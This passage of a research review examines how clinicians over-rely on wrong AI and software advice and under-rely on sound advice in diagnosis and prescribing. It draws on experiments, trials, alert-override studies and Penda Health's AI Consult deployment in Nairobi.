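| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The doctors reasonably followed the labels at first, when they had nothing else to go on, but they were wrong to still believe them after 60 patients whose outcomes contradicted the labels.

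The doctors' decisions help to explain why. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and about 17 of the others. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients would recover in the first group and about 14 in the second. A doctor comparing these totals would see the difference the AI had predicted. But the whole difference arose because doctors withheld the drug from ten more patients in the second group, about five of whom would otherwise have recovered. To discover that the label was wrong, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients, about 70% of whom recovered in each group.

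When the drug did nothing, patients labelled highly sensitive recovered as often as the rest, but the average doctor would still see about 16 recoveries after a dose in the highly sensitive group and about eight in the other. Counting only these recoveries makes a useless drug look effective, and more effective in the highly sensitive group. Untreated patients recovered as often as treated ones, which was evidence that the drug did not work, but the average doctor left only six or seven patients in the highly sensitive group untreated.

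The correlations fit this account. In the second experiment, doctors who gave a group more doses tended to rate the drug as more effective for that group, with a correlation of 0.57 for patients labelled less sensitive and 0.23 for the others. In the first, the correlation was 0.40 for patients labelled less sensitive and not statistically significant for the others, perhaps because most doctors treated nearly all of those others. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot prove that the number of doses caused the ratings.

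A simpler error may also have contributed. The ratings for the highly sensitive group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some doctors may have rated the drug by that percentage without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway. That would explain why they rated a useless drug so highly, though not why they gave the other group lower ratings.

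In the first experiment, the doctors rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how many doses they gave, further evidence that trust questionnaires are a poor guide to reliance. The pattern may not have depended on the involvement of an AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among anonymous internet users, without explicitly presenting the labels as the work of an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which the same wrong advice worsened physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

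A clinic that audits its software could repeat the doctors' mistake. Suppose a tool wrongly marked frail patients as unlikely to benefit from apixaban. Doctors would prescribe it to fewer of them, more of them would have strokes, and comparing strokes by label would seem to confirm the tool's advice. The audit would have to make that comparison separately for treated and untreated patients, and account for why doctors treated some and not others.

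### Wrong advice from language models

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They described it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and *NEJM AI* published the study in 2026. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

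Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three assessors who did not know each physician's group then scored the diagnoses and the reasoning.

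The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted gap in the leading-diagnosis score was 18.3 points. That score isn't simply the percentage of correct diagnoses, because a reasonable alternative earned half marks, according to MedPath's copy of the trial's registry entry.

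Those averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap in overall score on the flawed cases would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a short summary of the trial, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The average for the group offered flawed advice therefore probably includes some doctors who never saw the errors.

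It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from doctors being misled, because the trial had no group working without AI. A doctor who receives a flawed recommendation also loses the help a sound one would have given, so some gap could appear even if nobody believed the errors. Lyell and colleagues could separate the two effects because their students also prescribed without alerts. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained doctors either. The trial therefore shows that trained doctors did worse with flawed advice, but not whether the course had made them less vulnerable to it.

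*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) includes unaided answers from its 46 physicians. Their relative AI-reliance was 64.3%. Their relative self-reliance was 64.6% (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%), which means they gave up roughly a third of the right answers that the model contradicted. Their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's advice, because they switched from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse.

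A model's own errors may affect clinicians differently from planted ones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, looked at cases in which the AI's own suggestion was wrong. Doctors who could see the suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis 56.9% of the time, compared with 40.4% for doctors who could not see it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors who could not see the suggestion presumably made the same mistake because the features of the case that misled the AI misled them too. Without this comparison, the study would have attributed far too much of the agreement to automation bias.

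### What makes clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice

Inexperience is the best-supported cause of following wrong advice, and the best-known figures on it come from breast imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience gave only partial protection, as the share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists.

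A missing prompt can also mislead experienced readers. The same review describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This resembles the omission errors Lyell and colleagues found, though the study was small and deliberately used many cases in which the AI was wrong.

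*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, also found that training was strongly protective, with an odds ratio of 0.09 for the more advanced residents. The study included only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Experience probably helps by giving the clinician independent grounds to disagree. A radiologist can look at the mammogram and see that the suggestion doesn't fit. The physicians in the two experiments by Vinas and colleagues averaged 13.1 and 10.6 years of experience, but that experience couldn't help them judge an invented drug, and they made the same mistakes as the lay participants had. If this explanation is right, a cardiologist who would catch a wrong dose of apixaban might well accept a wrong dose of a drug she seldom prescribes.

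Senior clinicians may also reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study of ear images, professors accepted 65.8% of the AI recommendations that contradicted their first diagnosis, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents. When the professors rejected a recommendation, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases.

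*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that users defer more to a system when its output is harder to confirm independently. The evidence on workload and time pressure is weaker. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) says that reviews have found automation bias to be more common under time pressure, but this is a second-hand summary. According to Lyell and colleagues, most human-factors researchers believed that automation bias occurred only when people had several tasks to juggle, but the students in their own study showed it with a single task. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. A crowded clinic may well make the problem worse, but clinicians can follow wrong advice even when they are not rushed or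 distracted.

Language models add the risk that a wrong answer will look expert. *Black Box Warning* gives the example of a treatment plan that GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, wrote for a patient with HIV and fungal meningitis. The plan was detailed and well organised, but it included starting HIV drugs within two weeks, even though a randomised trial had found that starting so early increased deaths. A non-specialist could easily have missed the error. When asked to assess the plan, GPT-4 approved it and cited a World Health Organization guideline that strongly advises against such early treatment.

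Confident wording and apparent evidence usually come together, so it is hard to tell which one persuades people. The false-reliance study provides some evidence about citations. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct advice 77% of the time when its answer had a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it did not. But physicians who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice 35% of the time when that advice had a supporting citation, compared with 92% when it did not. The two measures add up to 1.12 with a supporting citation and 1.26 without one, so physicians followed the model more readily when it had one but were worse at telling its good advice from its bad. Three physicians had judged which answers had support, and the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random, so the supported questions may have differed in other ways.

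### From the experiments to real prescribing

Experimenters make advice wrong far more often than a clinic would tolerate. Dratsch and colleagues made it wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, Qazi and colleagues in three of six, and Lyell and colleagues in half of the scenarios with alerts. These studies estimate how often clinicians follow wrong advice once they receive it. Estimating how many patients would get a wrong prescription also requires knowing how often the advice is wrong in practice. If 5% of apixaban recommendations were wrong and doctors followed 65% of those, about one prescription in 30 would be wrong as a result.

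Clinicians could accept a larger share of errors in practice, however. Frequent errors give participants a reason to be suspicious, which a doctor whose software is nearly always right does not have. Lyell and colleagues cite research showing that people monitor highly accurate automation less well and so are less able to detect its failures. The experiments may therefore overestimate how many patients wrong advice would harm, but underestimate how likely a doctor is to miss a single rare error.

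In the ear study, where most of the advice was good, clinicians accepted 395 recommendations that contradicted their first diagnosis, and their final diagnosis was right in 379 of those cases. Across all 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 wrong first diagnoses with AI support and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. The AI had disagreed with the first diagnosis in only 13 of those 46 cases, so clinicians lost at most 13 right diagnoses by following contrary advice.

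Vinas and colleagues used a fictitious drug so that prior knowledge could not affect the results. Doctors know a good deal about apixaban, which should help them question a wrong label. But the doctors in the experiment learned each patient's outcome at once, and even that feedback failed to correct them. A doctor who withholds apixaban gets much less informative feedback, because a stroke may happen years later or never, and the doctor can seldom tell whether the drug would have prevented it.

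Most of the other experiments tested diagnosis, and it is unclear whether wrong treatment advice is easier or harder to resist. A doctor can recalculate a dose or look up an interaction, whereas checking a diagnosis may mean working through the whole case again. A pharmacist may also catch a wrong dose before the patient takes it. But the students in the 2017 experiment could consult a drug reference and still withheld safe medicines, while clinicians in a study of antibiotic prescribing resisted wrong advice. A wrong diagnosis can also lead directly to a wrong prescription, as it did for the patients who received unnecessary anticoagulants after a computer misread their heart tracings.

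Field evidence from 2025 and 2026 is sparse and mostly indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centres where 19 experienced doctors started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Relying on AI prompts may have made the doctors less vigilant, but changes in the patients or the season could also explain the fall. The study did not examine how doctors responded to wrong advice.

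The review also cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The claims do not establish fault, and a few claims cannot show how often clinicians follow wrong advice. Evaluations of prescribing tools in real clinics could give a better estimate, but they often lack an independent judgment to compare with the software's. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), for example, the clinician who assessed the system saw its output before making a judgment.

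## When clinicians reject or ignore sound advice

Under-reliance leaves more evidence in real clinics than over-reliance does, because prescribing software can log every alert that a clinician overrides. In these logs, clinicians override most of the alerts they see. But many alerts are unsound, and overriding those isn't under-reliance, so the logs alone cannot show how often clinicians reject good advice.

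### How alert fatigue develops

Clinicians who see too many alerts of little value develop a habit of dismissing them, called alert fatigue. Suppose the prescribing software shows a doctor 50 interaction alerts a week, two of which warn of a real danger. At first she reads them all and finds nothing to change for the other 48. Closing an alert unread takes one click and almost never has a consequence she can see, so after some weeks she closes them as soon as they appear. When an alert warns that a new antifungal drug will raise the level of apixaban in her 81-year-old patient's blood, she closes it too, because it looks like all the others.

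Her habit of closing alerts unread is reasonable if most of them concern minor interactions, since reading them may take more time than the harm prevented would justify. The same may be true of checking a statin renewal. But she cannot tell a serious alert from a trivial one without reading it. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) describe the main drawback of interaction alerts as a burden that leads physicians to override important alerts along with unimportant ones. Alert fatigue can also coexist with automation bias, since a doctor who closes alerts unread may still make omission errors when no alert appears.

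*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, counted 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medicines. Outpatient doctors saw 38 alerts per 100 medicines, and inpatient doctors saw 323. Clinicians overrode 95% of the alerts, and for 37.7% they gave no reason.

Alert volume may not be the whole explanation, however. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, physicians at another hospital saw only about eight interaction alerts per 100 orders and still overrode 92% of them. They may have been tired of other alerts, which the study did not count, or may have found the interaction alerts unhelpful.

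### Override rates and justified overrides

Articles on alert fatigue often say that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues that covered 17 papers. These are the lowest and highest rates in studies of different software and different kinds of alert, and the reviewers noted that overriding may often be justified. Later writers have sometimes dropped these qualifications. Zimmerman, in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, attributes the range to "one study" and says that clinicians "ignore" the notifications. But a doctor who reads a drug interaction alert, decides that the patient needs both drugs and orders extra blood tests has overridden the alert without ignoring it.

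More recent rates are mostly near the top of the old range. Besides its own 92%, the study of interaction alerts lists recent results of 91%, 94% and 96% from other research. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found a lower rate among 24,849 interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had screened out many clinically unimportant warnings, and their clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts that remained. This is consistent with clinicians paying more attention to better alerts, though the practices may have differed from hospitals in other ways.

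In the same study, researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 338 of the 496, or 68.2%, to be appropriate. If that share held for all overrides, which made up 60% of alerts, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 19% of all alerts. But 19% understates the rate of under-reliance, because many of the other alerts were not worth following. If every accepted alert was sound, about 59% of all alerts were sound, and clinicians rejected roughly a third of those. The true share of sound alerts rejected could be lower, since the sample came from the heaviest overriders.

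Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 28.5% involved a drug combination that could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, 21.5% one that could cause serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of serotonin activity), and 16.5% one that could damage the heart. These percentages don't measure how many patients were injured. In the Saudi hospitals, reviewers assessed 307 alerts and found that the most common inappropriate overrides were of drug allergy alerts, which could expose a patient to anything from hives to anaphylactic shock.

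Clinicians are right to override some alerts because they are designed to benefit someone other than the patient. Zimmerman describes how the drug company Purdue Pharma paid Practice Fusion, which supplied free record software to physicians, to create alerts that encouraged them to prescribe Purdue's opioids. The software displayed about 230 million of these alerts between 2016 and 2019, and Practice Fusion agreed to a $145 million settlement in 2020. Doctors who dismissed the alerts would have raised the override rate while protecting their patients.

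### An alert that was hard to override

If clinicians dismiss important alerts, one remedy is to make dismissal difficult. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. They assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to standard practice or to an alert that almost completely blocked orders for the anticoagulant warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding.

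The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder, within ten minutes of the alert, the drug that had triggered it. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the near-blocking alert and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The alert worked very well by that measure, but it also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it at once. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The trial ended early because of these delays.

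At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given up the order after about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the near-blocking alert stopped about 85 more orders, with one known delay for every 21 or so of these. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the trial did not measure. Most people who take the two drugs together do not have a serious bleed, while the four delays affected patients with an immediate need. In terms of the checking rule, the alert reduced the harm from wrong orders but increased the harm when an order was right. A high acceptance rate can also partly reflect obstruction, since some clinicians who gave up the order may have been right to place it.

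### Rejecting advice from language models

A language model can advise on the whole case, so a clinician who rejects its advice can miss more than one warning. Goh, Gallo and colleagues drew attention to this possibility in 2024 with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 50 US physicians. All of them worked through written cases with their usual resources, and half could also consult GPT-4. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

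The trial cannot show whether the physicians received sound advice and rejected it, because the researchers did not record what each physician thought before consulting the model. There is also a simpler explanation for part of the gap. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they gave it the complete case and a prepared prompt, while the physicians chose for themselves what to type. A physician who asked only about one symptom may never have received the right diagnosis.

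GPT-4 is now an old model, and later results have been better. In a second trial with 92 physicians, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher on patient management decisions, roughly matching GPT-4 alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians also did better with the model's answers, but they rejected more than a third of the correct answers that would have fixed a mistake. A physician's opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the same pattern, in which AI usually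 helps clinicians but they don't get all the benefit available.

### Unanswered warnings in Nairobi

The largest body of evidence from routine care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. Penda's first language-model tool gave feedback only on request. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, and reviewers found many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct advice.

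Its successor, AI Consult, ran in the background using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reviewed the record as the clinician filled it in and returned a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician could open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge but did not have to act on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics after Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians access to the tool. OpenAI funded the study and employed some of the researchers.

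Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. During the main study period, they found 12.7% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, among clinicians with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%). The study's figures imply that about 49% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with about 57% without it, so errors remained very common by the raters' standard. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

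To see whether clinicians acted on serious warnings, Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red result. AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians without access, which gave Penda a comparison that alert logs normally lack. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red result, so showing clinicians the warnings had made almost no difference to how often the problems remained.

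Some clinicians saw the warnings and decided against them, but others never had a fair chance to respond. The software was slow, so warnings arrived late, and some clinicians wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. In earlier testing, Penda had also found that clinicians were uncomfortable changing a plan they had just explained to the patient, so it had moved the checks earlier.

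Penda then made several changes at about the same time:

- Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds and adjusted which problems triggered a red warning.
- Managers coached clinicians to write notes during the visit.
- Clinical leaders used training sessions to discuss real cases in which acting on a red warning had improved care, and a respected colleague in each clinic shared tips on using the tool.
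- Each clinician received their own rate of visits ending in red and saw how it ranked against those of their peers.

The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Part of the improvement came from clinicians avoiding problems before the first check, since the share of visits in which that check was red fell from 45% to 35%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Faster software, coaching and peer comparison overlapped, so the study cannot show which mattered most.

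Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings also gives them a reason to satisfy the software when it is wrong. The raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment warning, compared with 34% of those that ended in green. Red warnings were therefore informative, but the raters saw no treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with one. One clinician complained of receiving red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. By the end of the study, some clinicians had no visits that ended in red. They may have resolved every real problem, but some may instead have given up treatment they were right to choose.

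Patients sometimes came to serious harm after AI warnings went unheeded. Penda's staff filed seven safety reports about patients whose clinicians had the tool, and reviewers judged that in three of these cases, following the AI's advice would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. In one of the three, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after AI Consult issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The reviewers could not tell whether the clinician had seen the warnings, because the death occurred early on, when they did not always display properly.

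A later trial in the same network tested whether the tool improved patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although before adjustment there were 102 failures with the tool and 94 without it. One of the researchers told the station that detecting a meaningful difference would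 take about 139,000 people.

Agweyu and colleagues also asked an expert panel to review 1,000 red warnings, which gives the most direct measure of under-reliance in the Penda studies. The panel judged about 92% of the AI's recommendations to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the recommendations fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). Since clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, they had followed at least some of it in at least 484 of those 716. A log that recorded only whether a clinician accepted or overrode each warning would therefore miss most of the unjustified responses.

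The trial did not use rewards or penalties to encourage clinicians to follow the advice. Clinicians with the tool still wrote better treatment plans, with 71% higher odds that the panel would rate a plan as appropriate. Antibiotic prescribing for fever barely changed, at 76% of patients with the tool and 79% without it. Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of serious warnings, so the trial cannot show how effective the advice itself was. Fuller compliance might not have reduced treatment failure, because most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does.

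### Which error is more common

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) conclude in *Calibrating Reliance* that disuse, their term for keeping a wrong answer despite sound advice, is more common than over-reliance. They pooled six simulation studies in which more than 300 medical professionals interpreted knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy images. Participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

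Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice than at accepting sound advice. They adopted only about a third of the correct advice that would have fixed a mistake, but kept more than four-fifths of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. These figures are approximate conversions from the reported log-odds of the two kinds of error. The pooled log-odds differ slightly between the paper's text and its table, but the figures above hold for either set.

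The paper's headline score makes clinicians' reliance on the AI look worse than it was. Appropriate reliance averaged 28%, which Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe as "well below chance", but chance on this measure is not 50%. When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the measure counts the case as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident. A radiologist who was already certain of the right diagnosis would therefore lower the score when the AI agreed.

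The finding seems to conflict with the experiments on automation bias, but much of the difference comes from how often the AI is wrong. A clinician can reject sound advice only when the advice is sound, and can accept wrong advice only when it is wrong. The physicians in the false-reliance study made the two errors at almost the same rate, rejecting 36% of sound corrections and giving up 35% of their right answers. If we apply those rates to 100 disagreements, the commoner error depends entirely on the AI:

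| | AI right in 80 disagreements | AI right in 20 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice rejected | 29 | 7 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 7 | 28 |

Even if clinicians behave the same way, experiments that plant many errors produce a lot of over-reliance, and those with a fairly accurate AI produce more under-reliance. This cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies, because Cabitza and colleagues' participants also resisted advice at a higher rate than the physicians in the false-reliance study.

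The timing of the advice may account for some of the rest. Cabitza and colleagues' participants had to commit to a diagnosis and state their confidence in it before they saw the AI's advice, and people tend to defend an answer they have already given. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, doctors saw the AI's label before they decided anything. Penda's difficulty with warnings that arrived after the clinician had spoken to the patient also suggests that timing matters. However, answering first does not reliably protect against wrong advice, since the physicians in the false-reliance study also answered first and often changed right answers to wrong ones.

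According to earlier research summarised by Bjelogrlic and colleagues, novices tend to over-rely on AI advice, while experts may under-rely on it. The 12 radiologists who read knee scans for Cabitza and colleagues kept their own answer in 87% of disagreements with the AI. But seven orthopaedic specialists who looked for spinal fractures did so in only 56%, and theirs was the only study in which disuse did not predominate. That exception could be due to chance, since the study had so few participants and only 12 X-rays, or the specialists may have found the images hard and been less sure of their first answers.

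A drafted prescription reaches a clinician before she has settled on a dose, while an interaction alert interrupts her after she has decided. This difference suggests that she can accept wrong advice and reject sound advice in the same visit. If software drafts the wrong dose of apixaban and then correctly warns her about an interaction, she may be too quick both to sign the draft and to dismiss the warning.

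## How reliance differs between classes of drug

The harm a wrong prescription can do and the effort of checking it both depend on the drug, so under the checking rule a doctor should rely on AI differently when she prescribes an antibiotic, an antidepressant or apixaban. She can check some advice before the patient takes the drug, for instance by recalculating a dose, but she can judge other advice only by what happens afterwards. For some drugs, neither kind of check works well.

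### Antibiotics

A doctor who suspects a urinary tract infection usually has to decide on an antibiotic before she can know whether the patient needs one. Other conditions cause similar symptoms, and a urine culture takes two to four days. Even the patient's recovery doesn't show that the drug was needed, because some patients would have recovered without it.

A clinician deciding whether to prescribe an antibiotic also has to weigh the patient's interests against those of later patients. An unnecessary antibiotic usually does the patient little harm, while an untreated infection can lead to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But every course of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria, and most of that harm falls on other people later. In the earlier example of a sore throat, where the benefit of an antibiotic was nine times its harm, the treatment threshold was a 10% probability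 of bacterial infection. If the harm to later patients made the total harm three times as large, the threshold would rise to 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. At a probability of 20%, AI advice to withhold the drug would then be right, although it would be wrong if only this patient's interests counted. Clinicians who disagree about how much weight to give later patients will therefore also disagree about when to follow the AI.

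For hospital patients already receiving antibiotics through a drip, doctors must instead judge when a switch to tablets is safe. Switching early benefits patients and hospitals, but doctors do it too rarely, according to CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), a research network's account of its own study. In that study, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues' *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals each judged 12 written cases. They had the usual information, including a national decision aid, for every case, and for some they also saw recommendations from an AI model and from software that applied guidelines.

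In most cases the recommendations made no clear difference. *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions*, a trade-press summary of the study, reports that clinicians often kept to their own decision when the AI was wrong. The clearest change came in a case where the AI and the guideline software both recommended staying on the drip. Most clinicians who didn't see the recommendations chose to switch the patient to tablets, while most of those who saw them did not. The patient's real doctors had also stayed with the drip, but this is weak evidence that it was the right choice, because doctors often delay the switch. The clinicians saw both recommendations together, so the study cannot show how much of the change came from the AI.

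Bolton and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.13 for switching with the recommendations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). An effect that large would cut a switching rate of 50% to about 12%, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of a clear difference in most of the 12 cases. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Half of the clinicians disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions. The clinicians opened its explanations only 9% of the time, so few can have rejected its wrong advice because they had studied its reasons.

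### The same accuracy under two labels

Doctors might ignore an AI's prediction because they distrust AI or because they think the prediction is weak evidence. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) tried to separate these two reasons in *AI adoption by human experts*, a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. They recruited 372 Danish primary care doctors, from about a fifth of the country's clinics, and gave each six written cases of possible urinary infection. The doctors estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe, then received a positive or negative result and answered again. The result came from an AI tool for roughly half of the doctors and from a dipstick, a strip that changes colour in urine, for the rest.

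The researchers told both groups that their test detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one. If 50 of 100 patients had an infection, the test would be positive for 40 of them and for 20 of the others, so a positive result would raise the probability of infection from 50% to 67%. A negative result would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability to 25%, because the test would be negative for 10 infected patients and 30 of the others.

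On average, physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from physicians who hardly used the AI. About 34% of those who saw the AI result changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick. The physicians who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as their colleagues did to a positive dipstick.

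However, they responded too weakly to its negative results. The table below applies the study's fitted values for all physicians to a patient whose probability of infection starts at 50%.

| Result | Correct new probability | Physicians' estimate after dipstick | Physicians' estimate after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians raised their estimates after a positive AI result as much as they lowered them after a negative one, as though the two were equally informative. Huang and colleagues suggest that physicians learn in training that a negative dipstick result helps to rule out infection, but learn no such rule for the AI. Stating the tool's accuracy did not make up for that. They consider it less likely that physicians recognised the strength of a negative AI result but discounted it for fear of missing an infection, since that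 fear should have made them respond less to negative results than to positive ones. The experiment doesn't fully exclude this explanation, however, because a fear of just the right strength would also produce equal shifts.

After a negative result, physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic if the result came from the AI rather than a dipstick. They also prescribed 31% more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Under-reliance on AI therefore tended to increase antibiotic use, because physicians discounted its advice against treatment most.

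The smaller shifts were less clearly a mistake. The AI tool drew on the patient's medical history, and physicians had already used some of that history for their first estimate. A careful physician might have discounted the AI because it partly repeated what she knew. But the second part of the experiment suggests that few physicians reason this way. Physicians saw three more cases, each with an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. The researchers told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. These physicians changed their estimates as much as those who believed the two results were independent.

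That error also led physicians to prescribe more antibiotics. In cases with mild symptoms, they prescribed almost twice as often when a positive AI result came with a redundant positive dipstick as when an equally accurate AI result came alone. More than three-quarters of the physicians said it was important to see the dipstick result separately. Seeing it lets them check the AI, but it can also lead them to count the same evidence twice.

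Neither doubts about accuracy nor poor prescribing seems to explain why a third of physicians ignored the AI. The main result held among physicians who had thought the dipstick less accurate than the researchers stated. Danish registers showed no clear difference in prescribing quality between physicians who used the AI and those who did not, although the users tended to work in clinics that used email, video and microscopes more. Those who ignored the AI said they distrusted it or couldn't see how it worked. None mentioned legal liability, but Denmark compensates injured patients without holding an individual clinician responsible, so doctors elsewhere may worry about it more.

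These physicians used the tool once and never learned whether its advice was right. Experience might make them trust it more, or less if it failed early on.

### Antibiotic advice in routine care

Doctors outside experiments can be slow to act on conventional tests too. The University of Oxford (2026) reports that rapid tests alone did not reduce antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections in a randomised trial in 13 countries. It recommends combining tests with training and clear guidance on when it is safe to follow a result, and notes that doctors feel uncomfortable when a result contradicts their first assessment. The Danish physicians responded almost perfectly to dipstick results on paper, but they might hesitate more with a patient in the room.

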